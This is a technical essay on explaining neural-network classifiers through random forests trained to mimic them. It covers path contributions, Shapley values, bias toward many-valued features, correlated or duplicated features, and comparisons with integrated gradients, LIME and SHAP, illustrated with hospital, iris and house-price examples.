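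The alternative has two drawbacks. The first is computing time. The version of TreeSHAP that calculates marginal values has to go through a set of background instances for each explanation. The software's documentation recommends between 100 and 1,000 of them, according to Filom and colleagues. A larger set gives more precise values but takes proportionally longer. Filom and colleagues found a faster method for trees that repeat the same test across each level, a structure that ordinary random forests do not have. The method calculates the values for every leaf in advance. In the published version of their paper, they report that explaining 100 predictions of a model with 1,000 such trees then took 0.068 seconds, after 51 seconds of preparation without parallel processing.

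The other drawback is that the combinations can be unrealistic. To explain an instance with high X₁, the method takes values of X₂ from the whole dataset, so 34% of the combinations have high X₁ and low X₂, compared with only 1% of real instances. With the irises, the model might have to classify a flower with the long petal of a virginica and the narrow petal of a setosa. The values would correctly describe the model's outputs, but some of those outputs would be for flowers that do not exist.

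### Features with many distinct values

Another error favours features with many distinct values, and averaging over orders does not correct it. A yes-or-no feature can be split in only one way, but a measurement that differs for every instance can be split between any two neighbouring values, and some of these splits will separate the classes by chance. *Unbiased Measurement of Feature Importance in Tree-Based Methods* (2019) describes a simulation with 1,000 instances in which the outcome was pure noise, so no feature had any real importance. Over 100 repetitions, forests frequently ranked the continuous feature highest, and categorical features scored higher the more categories they had.

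Choosing features at random does not remove this bias. *Importance measures derived from random forests* (2021) reports it even in forests that do not select the best feature or split. *Understanding Random Forests* (2014) attributes it to errors in estimating how much a split reduces the mixing of classes. The estimate is too high for features with many values, and the error grows deeper in the tree, where few instances remain. Competition between features makes the bias worse but is not its source.

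Individual explanations have the same weakness. *From unbiased MDI Feature Importance to Explainable AI for Trees* (2020) calculated path contributions for a forest trained on data about Titanic passengers. The contributions of features with many values, including the passenger's ID number, varied widely, and this remained true after the IDs were randomly shuffled. A node with two survivors and two victims shows why. A test on the ID can always split off the passenger with the lowest number, whose predicted chance of survival then jumps from 1/2 to 0 or 1. The ID would appear to be a strong reason for the prediction, although it only served to separate that passenger from the other three.

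*A Debiased MDI Feature Importance Measure for Random Forests* (2019) proves an upper limit on the bias of MDI that is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest leaf, and concludes that deep trees are generally more biased. Path contributions add up to the forest's vote share because the leaves are pure, but pure leaves are often small, and chance has the most influence in small leaves. TreeSHAP does not avoid this problem, since its bias also increased with depth in the paper's simulation.

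A mimic forest has the advantage that its training labels contain no random noise, because the network always gives the same class to the same instance. Chance splits can still occur if there are few instances or many features. In the German credit data, for example, the loan amount is different for almost every applicant, while features such as whether the applicant has a telephone are yes-or-no. A larger contribution from the loan amount might partly reflect how many places a tree can split it.

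The 2019 paper attributes the bias to using the same data to grow the trees and to measure importance. Its correction, MDI-oob, measures importance on each tree's out-of-bag instances, which the tree did not train on. If a split on the passenger ID worked only by chance, it will not separate survivors from victims among the out-of-bag passengers. The correction by Welling and colleagues would not help with a new instance, whose contributions can still come from chance splits.

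*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) describes two similar corrections for Shapley values. One uses out-of-bag instances, and the other calculates the values on both the training data and separate data, then shrinks the training values according to how well the two sets of values agree. The paper's own method uses a deliberately pessimistic estimate of each feature's effect. This reduced the importance of irrelevant features with many values, but the authors do not claim that it removes the bias entirely.

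Such corrections suit a mimic forest. An expert wants to know what the network uses, and a split that fails on other instances labelled by the network is unlikely to reflect what it uses. The network could label the extra instances needed for the correction if someone can supply realistic feature values for them. Palczewska and colleagues' procedure includes no such correction.

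## Two duplicate measurements: equal predictions from different features

A mimic forest can agree with the network on every instance and still rely on different features. In an invented example, a hospital sends each blood sample to two laboratories, A and B, which test it for the same marker and record 1 if the marker is high and 0 if it is not. The marker is high in half of the patients, and the two results have never differed. A network classifies patients as high risk or low risk using only the result from laboratory A.

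Suppose the hospital trains a mimic forest that considers one randomly drawn feature at each split. Half of the patients at the root of a tree are high risk. If the tree draws A, its first test separates the two classes perfectly, and a patient with a high marker moves from a share of 0.5 to a share of 1. The same happens if the tree draws B. About half of the trees use each feature, so for a patient with two high results

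contribution of A = ½ × 0.5 = +0.25

contribution of B = ½ × 0.5 = +0.25

The forest has a fidelity of 100%, the baseline and the contributions add up to 1, and every explanation passes the certainty check at a distance of zero. Yet changing B alone never changes the network's answer. A hospital that trusted the contributions might cancel its contract with laboratory A, enter 0 for the missing results, and rely on laboratory B's results instead. The network would then classify every patient as low risk.

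Shapley values calculated for the forest would also be +0.25 for each feature, because this forest uses both. A better way of dividing up the forest's predictions cannot correct the mistake, because the mistake is in the forest itself.

Nor can the data show which result the network uses. Two of the four possible pairs of results never occur, and a network could give either class to each of them. Four different networks therefore give the same answers for all the patients in the data:

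| A | B | In the data? | Uses only A | Uses only B | Requires both | Requires either |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | yes | high risk | high risk | high risk | high risk |
| 0 | 0 | yes | low risk | low risk | low risk | low risk |
| 1 | 0 | no | high risk | low risk | low risk | high risk |
| 0 | 1 | no | low risk | high risk | low risk | high risk |

Apart from chance differences in training, all four would produce the same mimic forest. Vidal and Ferry describe a more general form of this problem, in which many models often predict almost equally well while relying on different features. Breiman named this the Rashomon effect.

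### Labelling the missing combinations

Suppose the hospital adds invented patients with the results (1,0) and (0,1) until all four pairs are equally common, and has the network label them. The network classifies (1,0) as high risk and (0,1) as low risk.

A tree that draws A first still separates the classes with its first split. In a tree that draws B first, half of the patients on each side of the split are high risk, so B's increment is zero. The tree then has to test A, which raises the share of high-risk patients from 0.5 to 1 when A is high. For a patient with two high results, A now contributes +0.5 in every tree and B contributes 0, which matches how the network works.

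The credit moves gradually. If the two results differ for a share s of the training instances, divided equally between (1,0) and (0,1), a tree that begins with B gives B an increment of 0.5 − s and A an increment of s. Averaging over both kinds of tree gives

contribution of A = 0.25 + s/2

contribution of B = 0.25 − s/2

| Share of instances where A and B differ | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
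| 10% | +0.30 | +0.20 |
| 30% | +0.40 | +0.10 |
| 50% | +0.50 | 0 |

With a share of 10%, the forest agrees with the network on all four pairs of results, but B still contributes +0.20. The remaining error comes from the order of the splits, as it did with cough and fever. It disappears if the trees consider both features at every split, because A separates the classes better and is chosen every time. But when there are many features and the forest draws only a few at each split, A will often not be among the candidates.

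### Correlated features

The same formulas apply if the two laboratories disagree about some patients. Features are rarely exact duplicates, but they are often correlated. Long iris petals also tend to be wide, and cell nuclei with a large radius have a large perimeter and area. The more strongly two features are correlated, the fewer instances could show which one the network uses. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of models that stand in for computationally demanding simulations, warns that correlated inputs can bias both the substitute model and the explanation drawn from it.

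Before training the forest in their study of breast tissue, Palczewska and colleagues removed features that largely duplicated others. This is safe if the network also trains without the removed features. But if the network still receives both results and the hospital removes A only from the forest's data, B contributes +0.5 and the fidelity is still 100%. The explanation would then include only B, which the network ignores.

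A safer option is to add up the contributions of strongly correlated features. The two laboratory results together contribute +0.5, which is correct for the marker whichever result the network uses. A doctor would learn from the sum that the marker matters, but the hospital couldn't use it to decide which contract to cancel.

### The cost of invented inputs

In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's TREPAN, which grows a single tree, already had the network label extra instances. Labelling takes little computation, but choosing the instances is harder. Twenty yes-or-no features have about a million combinations, and the 255 features of the COX2 molecules form 32,385 pairs, any of which might be correlated. Researchers who extract rules by active learning therefore select which inputs the network labels, for example by concentrating on those for which it gives the two classes nearly equal scores.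 This finds the boundary between the classes with fewer labels, but it can miss a pair of duplicates if the two features agree in every selected input.

Invented inputs can also be unrealistic. If both laboratories are reliable, no patient will have the results (1,0), and the four networks in the table will never differ in practice. A doctor who only wants to understand the classifications of real patients can treat the networks as the same. The differences matter to someone who worries that a machine might fail or who plans to change the data, such as the hospital that wants to cancel a contract.

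A network's answers to unrealistic inputs may also be poor evidence of how it handles real ones, because its training did not prepare it for unrealistic inputs. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from networks that classify graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. Each test graph has a random background attached to either a house-shaped group of nodes or a ring, and this shape determines the class. The network was trained on graphs whose connections were either present or absent, but many explanation methods give each connection a weight between 0 and 1. When the researchers set the connections in the shape to 0.9 and those in the background to 0.3, the network misclassified a graph it had previously classified correctly, although the shape was almost intact.

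A mimic forest trained on such answers would have to use some of its splits to copy behaviour that an expert will never see. One compromise is to change real instances slightly and discard any result that an expert considers impossible. This doesn't help with true duplicates, because any input that could separate their effects would have to give them different values, which is impossible.

### Hard labels and soft labels

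Palczewska and Markowska-Kaczmar's forest learns from hard labels, which give only the class the network chooses for each instance. Soft labels contain more information because they give the network's score or probability for each class.

Suppose two networks agree on the class of every iris, but the first relies on petal width and the second on petal length. Two virginicas have petals 5.5 cm long, but one's are 1.9 cm wide and the other's are 2.5 cm wide. The first network might give them scores of 0.65 and 0.95 for virginica, while the second gives both 0.85. With hard labels, the two networks would lead to the same forest. With soft labels, splitting on width between these two flowers reduces the error of a forest that mimics the first network, but not of one that mimics the second. The contributions then follow from average scores, as they did with cough and fever.

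Soft labels do not help with exact duplicates. Every patient with two high results receives the same score from the network, so a tree still fits the scores equally well whether it splits on A or B.

They are also less informative if the network has memorised its training data. Tanna, Bouarour and colleagues (2026), in *Pocket Foundation Models*, describe an extreme case in networks that use the whole training table for every prediction. If an instance is already in the table, such a network returns its known class. On a dataset with five classes, it gives that class a probability above 99.9%, whereas its scores for unfamiliar instances are typically spread over two or three classes. To avoid this, the researchers divide the data into five parts and have the network label each part using only the other four.

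This works for their purpose of building a fast and accurate substitute. It has a drawback for explanation, because the labels come from five versions of the network, none of which is the version in use. Their training procedure also gives the true classes 30% of the weight, which pulls the copy towards the true class wherever the network is wrong. An expert who wants to understand the network's mistakes would need to leave the true classes out of the training.

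### Fidelity near the instance

*A Survey on the Explainability of Supervised Machine Learning* (2020) distinguishes global surrogates, which copy a model over the whole training set, from local ones, which copy it only near one instance. A mimic forest is a global surrogate, but one can still measure its fidelity locally, as the share of similar instances on which it agrees with the network.

*Faithful to What?* trained a network to predict Californian house prices using only the middle 80% of areas by income, then fitted a linear model to the network's predictions. The fidelity, or the share of the variation in the network's predictions that the linear model reproduces, was about 0.65 in those areas and in the richest tenth, but only 0.29 in the poorest tenth. An explanation based on the linear model would therefore be much less reliable for a house in a poor area, and an overall fidelity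 figure would not show this.

In the richest tenth, the network's typical error rose from 0.52 to 0.93, and the linear copy became more accurate than the network. Local fidelity therefore helps an expert decide whether to trust an explanation of the network, but not whether to trust the network itself. These numbers do not apply to mimic forests, because a linear copy is much cruder than a forest.

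Local fidelity has its own drawbacks. With only ten neighbours, a single disagreement lowers it by ten percentage points. Whether it reveals the problem of the two laboratories depends on which neighbours are counted. It is 100% if they are all real patients. If they include (1,0) and (0,1), the trees split evenly on both, so the forest agrees with the network there only by chance. The low agreement would be a useful warning, but it again depends on patients who do not exist.

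### How closely trees can copy a recent network

The networks in the 2021 experiment were small, and networks for tabular data have improved considerably since. Some of the strongest belong to the TabPFN family, which are pretrained on many artificial datasets so they can make predictions for a new table without further training. Because these networks are slow, several groups have converted them into collections of decision trees.

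Tanna and colleagues did this for 153 classification datasets. Their best-performing network, TabICLv2, reached an average AUC of 0.908, and a copy made of up to 300 boosted trees reached 0.882. The copy took 1.9 milliseconds per prediction on an ordinary processor, while the network took 151 milliseconds on a graphics processor. The researchers report that the copy retained 96.5% of the AUC of the best network for each dataset.

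That figure does not measure fidelity to the network. CatBoost, a standard program for boosted trees, had an AUC of 0.876 when trained directly on the true classes. By the same measure, it would retain about 96% of the network's performance, even though it was not trained on the network's predictions. On a dataset of 1,104 instances with nine features, the copy was more accurate than the network, at 0.774 against 0.766, but a perfect copy would have had the same score as the network. Tanna and colleagues do not report how often the copy and the network gave the same class.

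The copies' lead over CatBoost was also larger on datasets with fewer features, averaging 0.011 on those with at most 21 features and 0.001 on the others. On a dataset of internet advertisements with 1,558 features, the copy scored 0.950, below both the network (0.972) and CatBoost (0.978). The researchers ran each configuration only once, so the results for individual datasets are uncertain.

The developers of TabPFN also offer tree versions of their networks. According to *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), the tree version outperformed standard tree programs on the developers' own collection of datasets with up to 10,000 instances. *TabPFN-3* (2026) claims that the converted model keeps most of the network's predictive performance. Neither report gives a rate of agreement between the tree version and the network. So trees can now come close to the accuracy of strong networks on many tables, but these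 studies don't establish how well trees copy a network's answers for individual cases, and they don't compare features.

### Whether models that agree use the same evidence

Two other studies did measure agreement on predictions and agreement on explanations separately, though neither involved forests. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven language models from four families. The researchers had not trained any of the models to imitate another. They wanted to know whether a model that anyone can inspect could help explain one that is available only as a service.

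The main test used 3,270 yes-or-no questions, each with a passage of text. The researchers recorded how strongly each model favoured "yes" over "no". They then removed one sentence at a time and measured the change, which shows how much the model relied on that sentence. For each pair of models, they calculated r², the share of the variation in one model's numbers that the other's could account for.

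| | Predictions | Effects of removing text |
|---|---|---|
| removing sentences, all questions | 0.718 | 0.451 |
| removing single words, all questions | 0.719 | 0.168 |
| removing sentences, true answer "yes" | 0.498 | 0.428 |
| removing sentences, true answer "no" | 0.407 | 0.429 |

The figures are medians over the pairs of models. The last two rows account for much of the difference between the first two, which on their own suggest that models often agree on an answer while relying on different parts of the text. If two models both tend to favour "yes" when that is the true answer and "no" when it is not, their scores will be strongly correlated over all questions, even if they are only weakly correlated among questions with the same true answer. Most of the gap disappeared when the researchers analysed the "yes" and "no" questions separately. Among questions that both models answered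 correctly, the gap was reversed, and when the answer was "yes" the figures were 0.214 for predictions and 0.559 for the effects of removing sentences.

The study therefore shows that agreement or disagreement between two models' answers is a poor measure of whether their reasons agree, though it does not show that models with the same answers usually have different reasons. The fidelity of a mimic forest is an even cruder measure, because it records only whether the forest and the network predict the same class.

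Chlenski and colleagues also found that explanations carried over between models better when the evidence was concentrated in one place. They used an open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to predict which sentence mattered most to GPT-4o. In the third of questions where a single sentence most strongly supported Qwen's answer, the prediction was right 82% of the time, compared with 29% by chance and 63% for choosing the sentence that shared the most words with the question. In the remaining questions, it was right 47% of the time. Something similar may be true of mimic forests, where an explanation dominated by one feature with no close substitute in the data is probably safer than one that divides the credit among several correlated features.

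Chen and colleagues' study of graph networks gives a more favourable result. To avoid the problem with weighted connections, they trained a second network that could handle them and explained that network instead. They then compared the two networks' predictions and the connections ranked highest in each network's explanation.

| Dataset | Same prediction | Expected by chance | Overlap of explanations |
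|---|---|---|---|
| artificial graphs (house or ring) | 93.5% | 87.0% | 89.7% |
| molecules that may cause mutations | 80.3% | 65.5% | 76.8% |
| molecules with fluoride and carbonyl groups | 82.8% | 62.6% | 84.4% |

The overlap is high, but the study doesn't report how much overlap to expect by chance. In its last round, the method keeps half of the connections in each graph. If the comparison did the same, two random selections would overlap by 50% on average. The second network is also much more similar to the first than a forest would be, because it has the same architecture. It learns from the true classes, so it is not a mimic in the sense of the 2021 method.

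Chen and colleagues also prove that the two networks have the same explanations if both are close to the best possible accuracy and each instance has only one set of connections that suffices to explain its class. The second condition fails for the two laboratories, where either result is sufficient. It would also fail for a molecule with two substructures that always occur together.

### Reporting what the copy leaves out

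An explanation based on a copy can at least state how much of the network's behaviour it fails to cover. Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPSHIFT*, do this for a different question, namely why a model's average prediction differs between two groups of people. They fit a single decision tree to a network and attribute the difference to changes in the share of people who take each branch. Any remainder comes from changes in the network's average output within the leaves:

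percentage unexplained = 100 × |part due to the leaf averages| / |total difference|

The researchers used a set of diabetes records to compare people whose family history indicated a low or a high risk. The network's average prediction was 0.083 higher for the high-risk group. A tree with ten leaves, grown in the usual way to match the network's predictions, left 73% of this difference unexplained. When the researchers instead grew a tree of the same size to keep the network's average prediction in each leaf as similar as possible between the groups, it left only 8.1% unexplained. Trees of this second kind left an average of less than 6% unexplained over 250 comparisons between US states and years in census data.

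The 73% figure is a reason for caution about mimic forests, because a tree grown to imitate the network was unsuitable for answering a question about that network. A forest trained to match the network's classes may also be a poor guide to what would happen if a feature changed.

For a single instance, the equivalent remainder would be the difference between the network's score and the forest's. If the network gives a patient a score of 0.95 for high risk and the forest gives 0.80, the contributions leave 0.15 unexplained. This difference is easy to calculate and worth reporting, but it would be zero in the example of the two laboratories because it compares only the models' outputs.

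Comparing two groups of patients can reveal more. Suppose a tree uses B, and the hospital applies it to patients from a second hospital where the laboratories' results sometimes differ. Within the tree's leaves, the network's average output would differ between the two hospitals, which would show that the tree does not capture everything about the network's behavior. Real data from a place where two features differ can therefore partly replace invented inputs and avoid impossible patients.

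### Rudin's objection

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) objects to any use of one model to explain another, partly because copies are imperfect. If a copy agrees with the original model 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and users who cannot tell which ones have no reason to trust any of them. This is less of a problem for a mimic forest, since anyone can compare its predicted class with the network's for each instance and discard the explanation if they differ.

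The more serious problem is that even a copy with nearly identical predictions "might use completely different features", as Rudin writes. Her example is a model that predicts whether someone will be arrested again after leaving prison. Most such models use age and criminal history but not race. Because race is correlated with both in the data, a copy could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule based on race, and a defendant would be wrongly told that race was why the model predicted an arrest. Rudin believes something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial program used in US courts, and concluded from it that COMPAS depended on race.

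Rudin suggests calling such results "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations. The +0.25 for laboratory B is an accurate summary, since patients with a high result from B are classified as high risk. It is false only if read as a claim about what the network uses.

Rudin proposes using a model that people can read directly. For predicting arrests, a list of three rules based on age and previous crimes was as accurate as COMPAS. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a stricter version, under which nobody could use an opaque model for a decision that deeply affects someone's life without proving that no readable model is similarly accurate. A hospital following this advice would have a rule that uses A, so the question about B would not arise. But the advice does not help an auditor who has to examine a network someone else chose, or a chemist whose network is clearly more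 accurate than any readable model.

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) replies that an explanation can be useful without being completely accurate. Scientific models also contain deliberate simplifications, and even a readable model is a simplified account of the world. The paper defends only explanations that lead to testable predictions, fit into relevant theory, and state where they apply.

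These conditions make the reply persuasive, but the forest trained only on real patients fails the first. Its contributions suggest that B matters to the network as much as A, and querying the network twice shows that this is false. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) presents critics of such explanations as holding that any match with the original model's reasoning is due to chance. That is literally true of this forest, because each tree picked A or B at random. It isn't true of the forest also trained on an equal number of invented patients, where every tree credits only A because of the network's predictions.

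One can turn the condition into a score. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a measure called faithfulness correlation. It replaces randomly chosen sets of features, all of the same size, with baseline values and records how much the model's output falls each time. It then correlates these falls with the sums of the contributions of the replaced features:

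faithfulness = correlation between (fall in the output) and (sum of the replaced features' contributions)

For a patient with two high results, replacing A with 0 lowers the network's output from 1 to 0, and replacing B changes nothing. Contributions of +0.5 for A and 0 for B therefore have a correlation of 1 with these drops in output. If the hospital had removed A from the forest's data, the contributions would be 0 and +0.5, and the correlation would be −1. If both contributions were +0.25, the correlation would be undefined because they do not vary. These are the only possible results with two features, but with more features the correlation can take intermediate values. The measure uses only the network's outputs and the contributions, so it can test any mimic forest, but it too requires running the network on a patient whose results disagree.

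## House prices: explaining the network directly or through a forest

Anyone who can run a network on new inputs can also calculate contributions from the network itself, without a forest. Some methods for this also analyse the network's structure, contrary to the claim by Palczewska and colleagues. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, passes the network's output back through its weights, layer by layer, until every input has a share. Robnik-Šikonja (2018) had already written that recent explanations of image classifiers relied mostly on this method or on gradients.

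Other methods, of which LIME and SHAP are the best known, measure how the output changes when the inputs change, without using the model's structure. *On the importance of interpretable machine learning predictions* (Lu, Swisher and colleagues, 2023) introduces this approach to cancer researchers. One of its example models is a neural network for breast cancer data with nine features per sample, like the data in the 2021 experiment.

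### Integrated gradients

A gradient measures how quickly the network's output changes when one feature changes slightly. It can be zero even for a feature that matters. Suppose a score rises from 0 to 1 as a feature rises from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. For an instance with a value of 2, the gradient is zero, although the feature is the only reason for the high score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solve this by choosing a baseline input and averaging the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the instance:

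contribution = (feature's value − baseline value) × (average gradient along the line)

With a baseline of 0, the gradient in the example is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second. The contribution is therefore 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score. In general, the contributions add up to the network's output for the instance minus its output for the baseline. The calculation usually takes 20 to 300 steps along the line and requires the network's gradients, which a service that returns only answers does not provide.

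Integrated gradients avoid the mimic forest's error with the two laboratories. If the network ignores laboratory B, the gradient for B is zero everywhere, so B's contribution is zero too. The method can also reveal faults in a network. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a network that predicts whether molecules are active against a biological target. They found that several atoms in one molecule had identical contributions despite being bonded to different atoms, because the network's architecture treated them alike. A forest trained on the network's answers could have given these atoms different contributions and hidden the fault.

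The main weakness is the choice of baseline. A feature with the same value in the instance and the baseline always contributes zero, however much the network relies on it. For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a black image, but there is no obvious equivalent for a flower or a house. The choice matters even for photographs. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports a test on 500 images in which a measure of explanation quality rose from 0.16 with a black image to 0.30 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

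The average of the data is a common alternative, but *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) warns that an average state may never occur in reality. If 40% of molecules contain a substructure, the average molecule contains 0.4 of it. *FRInGe* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to average the contributions over many baselines drawn from the data. The line can still pass through unrealistic inputs. For example, a line from a setosa to a virginica crosses petal lengths between 1.9 and 3 cm, which no iris in the dataset has.

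### LIME

To build LIME's local model, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many altered versions of the instance, run the network on each, and fit a linear model with a small number of features to the results. The coefficients are the explanation. Versions close to the instance count more, according to the weight

weight = exp(−distance² / width²)

LIME needs only the network's outputs, which can be hard labels. Like a mimic forest, it explains an approximation of the network, but this approximation only has to match the network near one instance, and it is fitted to inputs that may not appear in the data. For a patient with two high results, (1,1), LIME would also run the network on (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0). If the network uses only laboratory A, the best linear fit has a coefficient of 1 for A and 0 for B.

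The altered versions are random, so two runs on the same instance can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues describe LIME as fairly robust to this because of the weights. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disputes this and identifies the sampling as a source of uncertainty users should not overlook. More samples reduce the variation but take longer. Ribeiro and colleagues needed less than three seconds on a laptop to explain a 1,000-tree forest's prediction using 5,000 samples, but about ten minutes to explain one from a large image network.

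Taking more samples doesn't help users choose the width. At a distance of 1, an altered version has a weight of 0.37 if the width is 1, but only 0.02 if the width is 0.5. A wide neighbourhood may include a curve in the network's output that no linear model can fit. Users can check for this by measuring how well the linear model fits the samples.

### Shapley values of the network

Shapley values, which average a feature's effect over all orders of revealing the features, also work directly on a network. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a family of methods for estimating them. One of these, Kernel SHAP, needs only the network's answers and some background instances that supply values for the unknown features. It fits a linear model as LIME does, but gives each set of known features a weight that makes the coefficients equal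 to the Shapley values:

weight = (M − 1) / [(number of sets of this size) × size × (M − size)]

Here M is the number of features. With the four iris features, a set of one or three known features has a weight of 0.25 and a set of two has a weight of 0.125. The formula sets these weights, so the user does not choose a width. But the number of sets grows quickly with the number of features. Thirteen features have 8,192 sets, and combining each with 200 background instances would take about 1.6 million runs, so Kernel SHAP usually samples only some of the sets.

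These are marginal Shapley values, so the order of splits in a tree can't affect them. However, computing them requires the network to classify unrealistic combinations of known and background values. Excluding these combinations reintroduces the mimic forest's error, as the four networks for the two laboratories show. The table gives Shapley values for a patient with two high results, first with all combinations allowed and then with only those that occur in the data.

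| Network | A, all combinations | B, all combinations | A, real patients only | B, real patients only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses only A | +0.50 | 0 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| uses only B | 0 | +0.50 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| requires both | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| requires either | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 | +0.25 |

In the last two columns, a high result from A implies a high result from B, so each laboratory receives half the credit whatever the network does. The mimic forest gives the same values. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values in this second way but often calculate them in the first way, assuming that the features are independent. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two agree in general only if that assumption is true.

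Direct methods can also disagree about the same network. Suppose a network outputs the smaller of two features, their values are 1 and 3, and the baseline is zero for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first feature, while Shapley values divide it equally. Sundararajan and colleagues give this example and call the choice between the two methods somewhat subjective. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A direct method avoids the forest's errors, but its results still depend on its own assumptions, so users should report the baseline or background data with the results.

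### One house, two networks

A study of house prices used a network to copy a forest, the reverse of the 2021 method. *A method for explaining individual predictions in neural networks* (Oh, 2025) presents a direct method called NNexplainer, which multiplies each input by its weights and follows the products through the network. In Oh's example, inputs of 6, 6 and 10 with weights of 0.1, −0.2 and 0.4 contribute 0.6, −1.2 and 4 to a hidden unit. If the weight from this unit to the output is 0.4, they contribute 0.24, −0.48 and 1.6 to the output. When a unit's activation function changes the unit's total, the method scales each input's contribution by the same ratio.

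Oh trained a network on the Boston housing data, which have 13 features for each district and the median value of its homes in thousands of dollars. The network's average error was about 2.33, or $2,330. For one case, which Oh treats as a house, it predicted a price of 29.06. These are the contributions:

| Feature | Value | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| average number of rooms | 6.849 | +71.67 |
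| index based on the share of Black residents | 396.9 | +20.61 |
| pupils per teacher | 18.4 | −24.98 |
| homes built before 1940 | 70.3% | −13.05 |
| distance to employment centres | 3.183 | −10.33 |
| residents of "lower status" (the dataset's term) | 7.53% | −8.56 |
| seven other features together | | −6.30 |
| total | | 29.06 |

The rooms contribute about two and a half times the predicted price because the contributions add up to the whole price, not to its difference from the average. Oh scaled every feature from 0 to 1, so a feature at its lowest value contributes nothing.

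Oh also calculated SHAP values for the same network and house, starting from an average prediction of 23.18. The share of "lower status" residents contributed +2.14 instead of −8.56, and the share of industrial land contributed −1.02 instead of +0.54. These opposite signs need not mean that the methods contradict each other. If the network lowers its prediction as the share of "lower status" residents rises, this house's share of 7.53% lowers the prediction relative to the lowest share in the data and raises it relative to the average. A buyer who saw only the signs could draw opposite conclusions from the two explanations, even when both are correct.

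Oh then trained a random forest on the true prices and a second network on the forest's predictions. The second network's predictions correlated with the forest's at about 0.97. When Oh explained the same house with the second network, the contributions were very different, and the number of rooms now lowered the predicted price. NNexplainer produced both explanations, so the starting point can't account for this change of sign. Oh concludes that the network and the forest predict prices in different ways.

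The result is a reason not to explain a network with a forest trained on the true outcomes. Two models of the same data can rely on features differently, and such a forest contains no information about the network. If a bank replaced its network, a forest trained on sale prices would stay the same, and so would its explanations. A mimic forest would at least change wherever the old and new networks gave different answers.

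Oh did not train a forest on the first network's predictions, so the result does not show that a mimic forest would get the sign wrong. It also doesn't show that the number of rooms lowered the forest's predicted price, because the negative contribution belongs to the second network, which may have reached similar predictions through a different combination of features. The forest's own path contributions for this house would have helped to settle the question, but Oh does not report them.

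The correlation of 0.97 does not answer the question either. It means that the copy accounts for about 94% of the variation in the forest's predictions, but a copy that set every price 10% higher than the forest did would have a perfect correlation. Oh reports only one house and one training run per network. Two networks trained on the same prices from different starting weights might also disagree about the rooms, so without repeated runs we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the forest.

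### Forests and networks trained separately

Harris and Grzes (2019), of the University of Kent, covered more data in *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*. They trained forests and networks with one hidden layer on the true classes of five real datasets and several simulated ones. For each dataset, they explained 100 instances and compared how the explanations ranked the features. For the forests, they ranked features by how often each appeared on the instance's paths. For the networks, they used relevance propagation and sensitivity analysis, which uses the gradients at the instance.

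The rankings agreed better on some datasets than on others. For glaucoma data with 66 features and only 170 patients, the rankings from forests and networks were almost unrelated overall, but agreed much better on the five most important features. Harris and Grzes suggest that the many unimportant features were ranked almost at random. Accuracy did not reliably predict agreement. On data about abalones, a type of shellfish, all the models were right only about 55% of the time, yet the explanations agreed on most of the ranks.

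Some of the disagreement came from the explanation methods. For data on diabetic eye disease, sensitivity analysis and relevance propagation were used to explain the same type of network. Sensitivity analysis largely agreed with the forests, but relevance propagation missed two of the three features that all the other methods ranked highest. A difference between a network's explanation and a forest's is therefore weak evidence that the models themselves differ, which is another reason to interpret the explanations for the house cautiously.

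In simulations where the classes were random, no feature was informative, but the forests still ranked some features well above others. This tendency matters when a forest is used as a mimic. In the two smaller simulations, both network methods correctly ranked the features about equally. Harris and Grzes explain that a tree has to split first on some feature, even if that feature is only slightly better than the rest. This tendency helped when only one feature mattered, which the forests identified reliably but relevance propagation did not.

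The study does not test the 2021 method, because none of its forests was trained on a network's predictions. It also compares only ranks, so it could not have detected a change of sign like the one for the number of rooms.

### When a mimic forest is still reasonable

A mimic forest makes sense when only a log of the network's answers is available. Suppose a bank bought credit decisions from a supplier that has since closed, and an auditor has the old applications and the network's answers. The auditor can't use integrated gradients, LIME or Kernel SHAP, because they all require running the network on new inputs, but can train a forest on the log. The auditor also can't test the forest's feature contributions on the network, and should add up the contributions of strongly correlated features. The log must contain the network's answers, because a forest trained on who repaid their loans would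 explain repayment instead of the supplier's decisions.

Computing time can be another reason to use a forest, although not for networks as small as those in the 2021 experiment. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), a benchmark on tabular data, uses 50 steps for integrated gradients and 1,000 samples for LIME. The network for the COX2 molecules has about 33,000 weights, so 1,000 runs take roughly 33 million multiplications, which take a laptop a fraction of a second. The network that Tanna and colleagues converted into trees took 151 milliseconds per prediction. At that speed, 1,000 runs would take two and a half minutes, and explaining the predictions for 100,000 customers one after another would take 175 days. Processing many inputs at once would shorten this, but a forest would still be much faster. The bank could explain all its customers' predictions through the forest and check a random sample with a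 direct method.

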